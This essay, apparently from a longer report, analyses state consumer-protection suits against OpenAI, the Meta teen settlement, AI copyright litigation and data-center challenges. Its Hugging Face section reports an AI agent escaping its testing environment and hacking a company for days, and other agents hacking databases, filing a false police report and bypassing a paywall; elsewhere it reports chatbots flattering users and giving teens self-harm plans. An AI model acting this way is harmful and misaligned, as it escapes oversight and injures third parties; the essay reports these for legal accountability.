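A state that sues OpenAI for deceiving the public has to prove that the company misled people about its product, but not that ChatGPT caused anyone's death. Much of the evidence is in OpenAI's own advertising. By December 2026, nine states had sued the company mainly on this theory.

### What a state has to prove

Every state has a law against unfair or deceptive business practices, and most of these laws resemble the one the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces nationally. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that injury.

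A state usually doesn't have to prove that anyone was harmed. Iowa's Consumer Fraud Act applies "whether or not a person has in fact been misled, deceived, or damaged". If OpenAI falsely told Iowa's parents that its safeguards worked, the state wouldn't have to find a parent who believed it. It also wouldn't have to show that a teenager would otherwise have lived, which is the hardest thing to prove in the private injury suits. To get compensation for particular victims, though, the state would need evidence of what they lost.

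These statutes typically set a maximum penalty per violation. PPC Land reports that Florida is asking for up to $10,000 each, for which it must show that OpenAI knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The total depends almost entirely on what counts as one violation. In Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state puts ChatGPT's Florida users in the millions, including tens of thousands of children under 13. With illustrative numbers in those ranges:

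| One violation is | Assumed number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A misleading advertisement | 100 | $1 million |
| A child under 13 who uses ChatGPT | 30,000 | $300 million |
| Any Florida user | 3 million | $30 billion |

A $30 billion award is unlikely, because a judge can award less than the maximum and the Constitution forbids excessive fines. But cases can involve large numbers of violations. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children when, the state argued, it knew they weren't. New Mexico's maximum is $5,000 per violation, so the award implies at least 75,000 violations.

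Iowa allows penalties of up to $40,000 per violation, but under its statute repeating the same conduct to more people doesn't create more violations. A hundred distinct false statements would therefore cost OpenAI at most $4 million in Iowa penalties. A court order to change the product is a bigger threat than those penalties to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Florida's complaint

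Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026. The 83-page filing opens with one of OpenAI's slogans, "Built with safety in mind", to which the state replies, "Not so" (Waagmeester, 2026, *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit*).

Florida's weakest claims concern reliability. It objects to advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, and to Altman's description of GPT-5 as a team of PhD-level experts in your pocket. The state says the advertisements never mention that ChatGPT can be wrong, and cites a study in which about 45% of chatbots' answers about the news contained errors. But that study pooled several companies' chatbots, and ChatGPT displays a notice that it can make mistakes. Courts also tend to dismiss boasts like Altman's as exaggeration that no reasonable buyer takes literally.

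Florida has a stronger case against OpenAI's claim to parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. The complaint describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, whose researchers posed as teenagers. ChatGPT typically gave them a brief warning, then detailed plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury. OpenAI can say this evidence is out of date, because the researchers published it in August 2025, a month before the company launched parental controls. Florida replies that those controls work only if a family chooses to link a teenager's account to a parent's.

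The state also accuses OpenAI of collecting children's data without parental consent. Entrepreneur's *Florida Is Suing Sam Altman and OpenAI Over Public Safety Risks* reports that the state wants an order forbidding this for children under 13. Florida alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has no age check of any kind, but its complaint doesn't mention the age prediction OpenAI introduced in January. Federal rules require parental consent if a service is aimed at children or its operator actually knows that a user is under 13. Florida infers OpenAI's knowledge from widespread press coverage. That inference seems weak, because a company can know it has some child users without knowing which ones they are. The state cites the federal rule only as a standard and expressly makes no federal claim, which probably helped it get the case back into state court.

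Florida also wants to hold Altman personally liable, alleging that he chose which features went into ChatGPT. If a court accepted that, a settlement paid entirely by the company might no longer protect its chief executive.

### The eight suits of October 14

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed the next suits together, but each state brought its own. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, quotes several of the eight attorneys general on why they sued separately. Iowa's Brenna Bird wanted to use her own state's law, and Nebraska's Mike Hilgers wanted Nebraska parents on the jury. Kansas's Kris Kobach said it would be foolish to wait for Congress, where most of the more than 150 AI bills introduced had never had a committee vote.

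According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states' main charge is that OpenAI presented unsafe products as safe. In support, the states describe several of its best-known safety measures as a façade, including its nonprofit origins and the minimum age it set for its app. They say whistleblowers had warned the company, but it kept releasing models after too little testing. Like the private plaintiffs, they allege that ChatGPT encourages suicide and violence and flatters users to keep them talking. They add claims that it gives bad tax advice and damages critical thinking.

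Children's data is the second theme, and the claims vary with each state's laws. Montana relies on a state privacy law. *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026) lists three statutes for Nebraska, including one that regulates the design of online services for children.

The most ambitious request is about future models. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the states want courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models share human values. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) attributes this to only some of the demands. A judge would find such an order very hard to write because there is no agreed test for whether a model shares human values. The attorneys general also don't seem to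 want to slow the industry down. Hilgers said the United States must win the AI race, and West Virginia's JB McCuskey expects AI to cure cancer. They may see the request mostly as something to trade away in a settlement.

The way states pay outside lawyers could also favor money over changes in a company's conduct. Iowa's chief deputy attorney general, Steven Blankinship, proposed hiring the firm Kibler Fowler & Cave on contingency to investigate OpenAI and handle any lawsuit. A firm paid a share of the money recovered has less reason to hold out for an audit or a pause, unless its contract rewards those too.

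### The Hugging Face incident and Iowa's extra count

The states also rely on the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In a letter in early August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues described how an agent exploited a software flaw to leave its testing environment, reached the internet and spent several days hacking the company. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs say in their complaint that OpenAI noticed only days later.

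In their letter, the attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and protect employees who reported dangers. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* reports that they also demanded that the company immediately halt tests that prompt models to carry out advanced, multi-step attacks. That demand could backfire, since a developer needs some such tests to find out how dangerous a model is before releasing it. The attorneys general partly allowed for this by asking for a halt only until OpenAI could show that it could test safely.

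More incidents emerged that fall. The nonprofits' complaint says AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government health database and submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic's models submitted the police report and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data, so developers other than OpenAI could also face a suit like Iowa's.

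Iowa's petition includes a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which comes closer than any other claim in the nine state suits to regulating how a developer handles a model before release. But the count fits consumer law poorly. The only Iowa statute on Carolino's list is the Consumer Fraud Act, which covers unfair practices connected with selling or advertising. OpenAI wasn't selling anything when its agents attacked Hugging Face, and the state would have to show a substantial injury to consumers. Iowa could argue that the tests were part of making a product OpenAI later sold, or that OpenAI advertised its testing as safe. The second argument fits the statute better, but then OpenAI could avoid liability by saying less about its tests.

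### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI says it has built protections for younger users that many competitors lack, including parental controls and break reminders, and it introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the company requires users to be at least 13 and to have a parent's permission if they are under 18. OpenAI also says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day. The average is weak evidence against the states' allegation, because the people most at risk are those who talk to ChatGPT for hours.

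In court OpenAI will probably argue that ChatGPT's output is protected speech and that the people who came to harm were already in crisis. Both defenses are weaker here than in an injury suit because the states are mainly challenging what OpenAI told the public about ChatGPT. The First Amendment doesn't protect false advertising, and a user's earlier crisis has no bearing on whether an advertisement was true.

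Iowa has already had some success with this theory in the same county. In May 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the core of its suit against Roblox, a gaming platform. The state can go ahead with claims that Roblox misled parents about the number and quality of its safety tools, according to *Attorney General Brenna Bird Celebrates Victory in Fight to Protect Iowa Children* (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The Iowa District Court (2026) noted that third parties create most of the games on Roblox. ChatGPT's replies come from OpenAI's own product, so OpenAI should find it harder to blame someone else if its safety claims were false.

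### Investigations by other states and the FTC

Many more states are investigating than suing. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general warned a dozen AI companies about sexual conversations with children, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, and the Arizona Attorney General began investigating X's chatbot the same month. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI over Hugging Face in August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). British Columbia sued OpenAI in September over the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

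The largest state investigation involves 42 states. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served OpenAI with a subpoena on their behalf on June 12. ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users* says the investigators are looking at how the company keeps users engaged, what it does with their data and how it treats minors. OpenAI says it is cooperating. The group is as large as the one that sued Meta in 2023, whereas the October suits involve far fewer states.

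The FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported, and Anthropic warned that the investigation could force changes to how it designs its models. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It must obtain an order and can then seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook, for example, accepted an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of breaking privacy promises, and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating that order.

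### The Meta settlement

The closest model for a deal between the states and an AI company is Meta's August 2026 settlement. Meta was already losing in court. New Mexico won a verdict against Meta, and the Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube came a day later. In early August, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million for a fund to reduce harm to young people, bringing the state's total to $942 million.

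Later that month, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland. The trial was due to run through the end of October, but Meta settled within ten days without admitting wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta agreed with 52 attorneys general to pay up to $17.1 billion, of which $12 billion is guaranteed. Levy gives the total as $18 billion.

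Meta agreed to limit teenagers' daily use, restrict their access at night and hide like counts by default. Teenagers can also choose a chronological feed instead of one ranked by predicted interest. Within a year, Meta must be able to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults with a specified accuracy.

Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general will jointly choose an independent auditor to check whether Meta complies. The auditor gets access to employees, systems, raw data and internal documents, and can report directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta has to write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations don't otherwise bind the company. A similar auditor at a frontier developer could look at safety test results before a release. That would be a large gain for the states, which now learn about such tests mainly from company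 publications and employee leaks.

Meta will pay the remaining money, about $5 billion, and tighten its limits on teenagers if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent duties and comparable payments. They can do so through their own settlements, under new laws, or voluntarily if someone verifies their compliance. Within hours, Meta published a letter urging YouTube and TikTok to join, even though their agreement would cost it billions, presumably because it was more worried about losing teenagers to apps without the same limits.

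Settlement terms that depend on competitors' commitments are especially relevant to AI, because developers often say they can't slow down unless their rivals do. A company could promise the states some testing immediately and more once its competitors accept the same terms. Each competitor would settle with the states separately, which should be easier to defend under antitrust law than a private agreement among the companies.

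New competitors make Meta's settlement difficult to copy for AI. Under its terms, the condition that rivals have joined could stop being met if a similar app has at least 5 million teenage users who spend 30 minutes a day on it for four months. An AI version of that clause might fail quickly, since a Chinese developer could attract enough users within months and no state could easily force it to sign. Meta's duties are also easier to define, because an auditor can count the hours a teenager spent on Instagram but can't measure in the same way whether a developer has tested a model enough.

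Critics think the settlement is too lenient on Meta. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, points out that it doesn't restrict infinite scroll. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader who testified at the trial, wants Meta to be required to reduce harm by amounts measured by someone outside the company. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, objects that the states apparently have to keep the audits confidential, so parents won't see the data. Meetali Jain, who runs Tech Justice Law, says the terms rely too much on parents to police their children. OpenAI's parental controls are open to the same criticism.

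New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, went to trial on his own and won far more per person than the national settlement provides. The $942 million in awards comes to roughly $440 for each New Mexican, while the settlement's $12 billion comes to about $35 for each American. But Meta can appeal the New Mexico awards, while the settlement guarantees its payments, so the real gap is smaller than twelve to one.

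The age checks also raise privacy concerns. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has long opposed mandatory age verification because adults may have to hand over identity documents or face scans to read and speak online. The loss of privacy would probably be greater with a chatbot than with Instagram, since people ask chatbots about illnesses, marriages and legal trouble that they wouldn't want connected to their names.

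The settlement also leaves the suits by individuals and school districts in place, so an AI company that settled with the states would still face suits by families. King thinks AI developers will have much less time than the five to seven years that social media companies spent on their policies for children. The suits against OpenAI support her view, although the company hasn't yet lost any of them at trial.

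### Do safety commitments become enforceable promises?

Florida's lawsuit alleges that one of OpenAI's best-known safety commitments was a false claim. In 2023 the company said it would devote 20% of its computing power over four years to controlling AI systems smarter than humans. The state alleges that the team doing this work got only 1% to 2%, on older chips, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. The October suits cite the same pledge, and Tamlyn Hunt writes in Scientific American that he asked a federal court to restore it.

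The pledge may be hard to enforce. OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, which is far less than 20% of what it has now. Although it dissolved the team in 2024, it can argue that it still has time, because the four years don't end until mid-2027. A promise about the future is also usually deceptive only if the company didn't intend to keep it, or kept repeating it after abandoning the plan. Florida would then have to show that the pledge mattered to consumers, and few people choose a chatbot based on its maker's research budget. A parent is much more likely to care whether a teenager's account has working safeguards. Consumer law therefore works best for promises about the product, while many of the commitments that bear on catastrophes concern research and testing inside the company.

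Consumer protection law can cover statements outside ordinary advertising. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's supreme court let a man sue over letters and press releases in which Nike defended working conditions at its suppliers' factories. Nike settled the following year for $1.5 million. An AI developer's published safety policy looks similar if the company uses it to reassure customers.

Nike's reaction is the best evidence that such suits discourage companies from making commitments. It withheld its next corporate responsibility report and didn't publish another until 2005. An AI developer's lawyers might likewise delete every number from its safety policy, and the public would know less about what the company was doing. The companies that had promised the most would also face the most suits, because a company that had promised nothing would face little risk of a deception claim.

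AI developers can't go silent as easily as Nike did, because California already requires the largest ones to publish their safety plans. They also sell to banks, hospitals and governments, which may insist on specific assurances before they buy. Facebook and nearly every other company kept publishing privacy policies after the FTC began enforcing the promises in them, though lawyers learned to write the policies vaguely.

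A more serious limit is that a company can usually withdraw a commitment. If a developer announces that it will no longer pause training when a model fails a safety test, customers who sign up afterward can't claim that it deceived them by continuing to train. Consumer law punishes a developer for secretly breaking a promise, but a state that wants the promise to last has to get it into a consent judgment, as the FTC did with Facebook.

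## Copyright suits over training data

Unlike most other plaintiffs, copyright owners can sue a developer that has promised nothing, and many of them can collect a set sum for each work under US law without proving that they lost money. Book authors got $1.5 billion from Anthropic this way, about two months after a judge ruled that training on their books was legal.

### Acquiring, training and reproducing

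An AI developer can infringe copyright at three stages, and it may have a good defense for one and none for another. It first acquires copyrighted works by scraping websites, scanning paper books or downloading files, sometimes from pirate libraries. Its software makes more copies during training, as it cleans the text, splits it into short pieces called tokens and feeds them to the model. Later, a chatbot may reproduce some of the text in an answer, because the model memorized it or because the chatbot fetched a web page and copied from it.

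The main American defense is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors from the Copyright Act:

1. The purpose of the copying. A new purpose, which judges call "transformative", helps the defendant. Copying to replace the original hurts it.
2. The nature of the work. Novels get more protection than factual writing.
3. The amount the defendant copied, compared with what its purpose required.
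4. The effect on the market for the work, including markets the owner might reasonably enter.

The first and fourth usually decide the case. This is which side each factor favored in the three leading AI rulings:

| Factor | *Bartz*, training | *Bartz*, pirated library | *Kadrey*, training | *Ross*, trial judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Anthropic | Authors | Meta | Thomson Reuters |
| Nature | Authors | Authors | Authors | Ross |
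| Amount | Anthropic | Authors | Meta | Ross |
| Market | Anthropic | Authors | Meta, for lack of evidence | Thomson Reuters |
| Result | Fair use | Not fair use | Fair use | Not fair use, affirmed on appeal |

### *Bartz* and *Kadrey*

In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), Judge William Alsup of San Francisco called training on books "transformative — spectacularly so". Anthropic had copied the books to teach its model how language works, and the authors who sued didn't claim that Claude had given users copies of their books. They feared a flood of competing books, but Alsup compared this to complaining that schools teach children to write well.

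Alsup treated Anthropic's library as a separate use. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books and meant to keep them indefinitely, whether or not it trained on them, and he ruled that this wasn't fair use. Anthropic had also bought millions of paper books, cut off their bindings and scanned them, which he allowed.

Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but much more reluctantly. Thirteen authors had sued Meta over the training of its Llama models. Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative, but unlike Alsup, he considered the developer's downloads from pirate libraries together with the training they were used for. If Alsup had done the same, Anthropic might never have faced a trial over its library.

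Chhabria's ruling is best known for its theory of market dilution. A model trained on romance novels can produce endless new ones, which could take sales from human authors even if they share no sentences with the originals. He thought this could often defeat fair use, but the plaintiffs had offered almost no evidence of it, so Meta won. Sag stresses in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* that Chhabria's discussion of dilution was dicta, meaning it wasn't necessary to the result and isn't binding.

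The theory has a problem with causation. If Meta had left one novelist's books out of Llama's training data, the model would write romances just as well, so her books didn't cause the flood of competing books. Her best answer is that courts applying the fourth fair use factor also ask what would happen if everyone copied as the defendant did. Sag, a law professor at Emory University, argues that individual copyrights are a poor fit for such a collective harm. His objection seems right in copyright theory, but it leaves authors with no remedy if their incomes collapse.

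### What *Ross* decided and left open

The Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the Virgin Islands, issued the first appeals ruling on September 29, 2026. The case concerned Ross Intelligence, a now-closed startup that had built a search engine for legal research. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos using thousands of headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. Headnotes are Westlaw editors' short summaries of the legal points in a court opinion.

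In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for three judges that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The headnotes were original enough for copyright, and Ross had used 2,243 of them to build a direct competitor with a very similar purpose. Ross argued that it had only trained on the headnotes and never displayed them. The court replied that training was an "intermediate step" and the use "minimally transformative at best" (quoted in TechSpot, *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*).

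The ruling leaves open the main question about frontier models, which is whether training a model that writes new text is transformative. The judges didn't have to decide this because Ross's system answered questions with passages from existing court opinions and wrote nothing itself. They also had no reason to consider dilution, since Ross's product replaced Westlaw directly and some law firms had switched.

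Still, the court's reasoning could apply to other AI products. The judges looked past the training step to the purpose of the finished product. A news publisher can argue that ChatGPT also tells people the news. A novelist would have a harder time making that argument, because few people use ChatGPT in place of a particular novel. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* expected tests of the ruling's reach almost immediately. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, published Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), while Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use.

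Judges also disagree about lost licensing fees. Alsup and Chhabria refused to count the fees authors might have charged for training, because the argument is circular. Every fair use costs the owner a fee she could have demanded if the use weren't fair. But the trial judge in *Ross* held that harm to a potential market for AI training data was enough, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reads the appeals ruling as a general rule that training isn't fair wherever such a market exists or is emerging. That reading goes well beyond the court's own summary of its holding, which rests on competition and similarity of purpose.

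Ross had until November 3 to ask the Third Circuit for a rehearing. According to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026), Ross intends to seek Supreme Court review.

### The OpenAI litigation in New York

The most important pending litigation is the group of suits against OpenAI and Microsoft before Judge Sidney Stein. The Authors Guild and the *New York Times* filed two of the best-known complaints in late 2023. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide fair use without a trial (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Stein hadn't ruled by mid-November.

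On September 1, the US Justice Department sided with OpenAI in a statement of interest, a brief the government may file in lawsuits to which it isn't a party. *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) summarizes the brief's main points. The department considers training highly transformative and calls the dilution argument "deeply flawed" because copyright doesn't protect a writer from new works that are merely in the same genre. It also wants courts to judge a model's outputs separately from its training. It warns that mandatory licensing would harm national security and leave the market to the few companies that could afford the fees.

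Stein is free to ignore the Justice Department's statement. Ross had cited it to the Third Circuit, and Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reports that Thomson Reuters disputed its relevance. Ross lost a few weeks later, though the statement was about language models, which Ross did not have.

PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) presents the news publishers' reply. The publishers argue that ChatGPT delivers news to readers just as they do, that OpenAI copied whole articles, and that the defendants must disprove market harm. They say the defendants' own experts admit the models could generalize without news articles, so OpenAI had no good reason to take them. They also say OpenAI designed its software to remove the information identifying each article's owner.

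OpenAI answers that the publishers confuse training with web browsing, the separate feature that lets ChatGPT discuss current events. Its expert counted 24 verbatim reproductions in a sample of 20 million conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one in 830,000, a rate that would still produce roughly 1,200 in a billion conversations. OpenAI also says that it didn't bypass paywalls and that *Ross* doesn't apply.

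In a brief supporting neither side, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, suggested that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). If Stein ruled this way, the decision would change how ChatGPT searches the web without affecting how OpenAI trains models.

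New York precedent makes licensing fees especially important here. In 1994 the appeals court above Stein ruled against Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles, partly because publishers already had a workable system for selling permission. Each licensing deal OpenAI signs to reduce its legal risk is therefore also evidence that a market exists. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, responds that companies often pay for access to an archive or to avoid a lawsuit, and that such deals don't prove a broader market for training rights exists.

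### Munich and London

Two European courts have considered whether a model can itself be an illegal copy. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs that ChatGPT recited in response to simple prompts. In November 2025 a Munich court held that the model had memorized the lyrics and that this made its parameters a reproduction of them. German law lets companies copy works to analyze them, but the court found that this exception didn't cover memorization. It also held OpenAI, not the user, responsible for the output.

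A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty, a photo agency, said Stability had trained its image generator on millions of its pictures. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that the training had happened in Britain. It also argued that the finished model was an infringing copy that Stability had imported into Britain. Justice Joanna Smith rejected that argument because the model didn't store any of Getty's photographs. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim over early versions that sometimes reproduced its watermark.

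The two rulings may conflict less than they appear to, because the German court had found that the model contained the lyrics. The Munich judgment was open to appeal when it was issued, and Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on whether a model can be an infringing copy.

Memorization varies a great deal between works. In *Kadrey*, Llama couldn't produce more than 50 words in a row from the plaintiffs' books, but A. Feder Cooper and colleagues, in a paper Sag cites, found that a version of Llama had memorized almost all of the first Harry Potter book. If other courts followed the Munich court, developers would have a strong reason to remove duplicates from their training data and test for memorized passages, which they could do without making their models less capable.

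### Why the sums give plaintiffs leverage

US law sets statutory damages at $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. According to Rijo, news publishers assert 10.8 million works against OpenAI. If all of them qualified, statutory damages would total between $8.1 billion and $1.62 trillion.

OpenAI disputes who owns millions of the articles and whether the publishers registered them properly. Owners generally can't get statutory damages unless they registered the work before the infringement began or soon after publication. The two sides also disagree about whether each article is a separate work, since the law counts a compilation as one work. If compilations averaged 100 articles each, the 10.8 million articles would count as 108,000 works.

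Anthropic's authors lost most of their numbers in a similar way. The seven million pirated files included duplicates and unregistered books, and the final list came to 482,460 works, about 7% of the files. The settlement paid roughly $3,000 for each, four times the legal minimum and 2% of the maximum. These are the possible totals under several assumptions:

| Works that qualify | At $750 each | At $3,000 each | At $150,000 each |
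|---|---|---|---|
| All 10.8 million news works | $8.1 billion | $32.4 billion | $1.62 trillion |
| 7% of them (756,000) | $567 million | $2.3 billion | $113 billion |
| One per 100 articles (108,000) | $81 million | $324 million | $16.2 billion |
| The books in *Bartz* (482,460) | $362 million | $1.45 billion | $72 billion |

The trillion-dollar figure is mostly theoretical. OpenAI could argue that any infringement wasn't willful because two federal judges have held that similar training was fair use, and a court might find such a large award unconstitutional. But the suit could be valuable to the publishers even at the minimum award. If all 10.8 million works qualified, that minimum would be $8.1 billion, and a 10% chance of winning it would be worth $810 million in expectation.

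The number of works matters even more in a class action. Alsup certified a class of book owners in July 2025, which expanded the case from three authors' books to hundreds of thousands. Anthropic agreed to settle the next month. It had already won on training, but the trial over its pirated library was due in December, and a jury could have awarded more than the company could pay. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to Mills.

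### Have the suits changed how companies train?

Developers now pay for some of their data. News Corp's 2024 deal with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, and Reddit reportedly gets about $60 million a year from Google. The suits probably made such deals more common and more expensive, but they didn't start the practice, since the Associated Press licensed its archive to OpenAI in July 2023, before the Authors Guild or the *Times* sued. Developers also get fresh articles and convenient access from the deals, which they might want even if training were certainly legal. Sag points out that the deals cover a tiny fraction of the text frontier models need.

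The clearest change is in how Anthropic acquires books. Alsup recounts that the company lost its enthusiasm for pirated books "for legal reasons", and in early 2024 it hired a former Google Books executive to get hold of books in other ways. That was months before the authors sued Anthropic, though not before other authors had sued OpenAI and Meta, so the threat of litigation may deserve some credit. Anthropic then trained on many of the same kinds of books, having paid for them. At $10 for a used copy, two million books cost $20 million before scanning, which is little for a frontier developer. (An Axios article that Sag cites reports that someone has since urged the Federal Trade Commission to investigate AI companies for destroying books.)

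Destruction orders have so far had little effect on models. The *Bartz* settlement requires Anthropic to delete the pirated files, but not the models it trained. The *Times* complaint asks the court to order the destruction of every OpenAI model that incorporates the newspaper's articles. A judge can order infringing copies destroyed, but to order the same for a model would first have to accept something like the Munich court's view that a model is a copy. By then OpenAI would probably have replaced those models. Plaintiffs have also struggled to stop training while a case is pending. In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee refused to bar Anthropic from training on music publishers' lyrics because the publishers hadn't shown irreparable harm.

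The suits have revealed a good deal about training data, mostly through discovery. Court records in *Kadrey* show that Meta discussed spending up to $100 million on licenses, then turned to a pirate library after employees had taken the question to Mark Zuckerberg. Laws may do more than lawsuits to make disclosure routine. The EU requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and California has a similar law, which xAI is challenging.

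But fear of liability also gives companies a reason to disclose less about their training data. Meta's paper on the first Llama model, in February 2023, named Books3, a collection of pirated books, as a source. Its paper on Llama 2 that July described the data only as a new mix from public sources. Book authors had first sued Meta just eleven days earlier, so Meta may have decided to disclose less before the suit, and it also had competitive reasons to do so. Less disclosure hinders safety researchers, who want to know whether a model was trained on, for example, virology papers or the tests they use to evaluate it.

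The copyright suits did not visibly slow frontier training. Anthropic announced $13 billion in new investment the same week the authors filed their settlement, and it released two more capable models before the end of 2025. OpenAI moved from GPT-4 to GPT-6 while the New York suits were pending. It delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in fall 2026, but TechSpot attributed the delay to safety concerns. Developers might have moved faster without the suits, but any such effect was too small to see.

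### Do licensing costs favor the largest firms?

The Justice Department's warning about an oligopoly is plausible if fees don't depend on a developer's size. Suppose a full set of licenses costs $300 million. That would add 3% to the costs of a company that spends $10 billion on training, but 60% to those of a newcomer that spends $500 million. The newcomer would also have to pay before earning anything, while its older rivals trained for years without paying and can now pay settlements out of revenue. Google and Meta also have the advantage of the posts and videos their users upload.

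Fees for training data could instead depend partly on the developer's revenue, just as radio stations pay songwriters' societies partly according to the stations' revenue. Sag doubts that this would scale, because songwriters' societies manage millions of rights and a frontier model would need billions. Computing is also a much higher barrier than licensing, so a startup that can't raise $300 million for data couldn't train a frontier model anyway.

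People who study market power don't agree with the department either. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, backed the publishers in New York, and the economist Joseph Stiglitz joined a brief supporting them. Engine, which lobbies for startups, backed OpenAI, as did the smaller AI companies Midjourney and Runway. This is some evidence that startups fear the cost, although Midjourney and Runway have also trained on other people's work and would benefit directly from an OpenAI victory. Flat fees probably would help the largest firms against slightly smaller companies, but they would make little difference to whether a newcomer could reach the frontier.

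### Copyright as a brake on development

Some people who worry about AI catastrophes would welcome that cost, because they want development to slow down. They can support plaintiffs who already have standing, money and large potential damages, all of which a suit over a future disaster lacks. Sag's argument that nobody could license the trillions of tokens used to train a frontier model also helps them. If he is right, a complete win for the plaintiffs would be closer to a ban on current training methods than to an added expense.

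A complete victory is unlikely, however. The Justice Department already treats AI training as a matter of national security, and Congress could legalize it. Developers could also train in countries with more permissive laws, such as Japan. The EU has tried to close that gap. *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts the American position with Recital 106 of the EU's AI Act, which says that anyone selling a general-purpose model in Europe should respect European copyright rules wherever the training took place. But a recital only explains a law and creates no duty by itself.

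A partial victory would probably make training more expensive without making it much slower or safer. The publishers themselves argue that OpenAI's models didn't need news articles. If so, losing them would matter little. Developers can also use older books, text written by other models, and mathematics and programming problems that a computer can check. The last of these help most with the technical skills that worry safety advocates. Copyright makes developers pay as much for a love story as for a textbook on pathogens, so it gives them no reason to leave out the dangerous material first.

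Safety advocates also can't count on the plaintiffs to keep litigating. Most copyright owners want control over their work and a share of the money, and a publisher that gets a good enough offer will license its archive to train the next, more capable model.

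## Environmental and permitting suits against data centers

Copyright suits can make training more expensive, but suits by neighbors can sometimes stop a data center from being built. In the United States, a developer can start training a model without anyone's permission, but building a data center requires suitable zoning, a great deal of electricity, often water for cooling, and an air permit if the site will burn much gas. Opponents can challenge each of these approvals. They also have little trouble establishing standing, since people who live half a mile from gas turbines breathe the exhaust.

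### Four ways to challenge a data center

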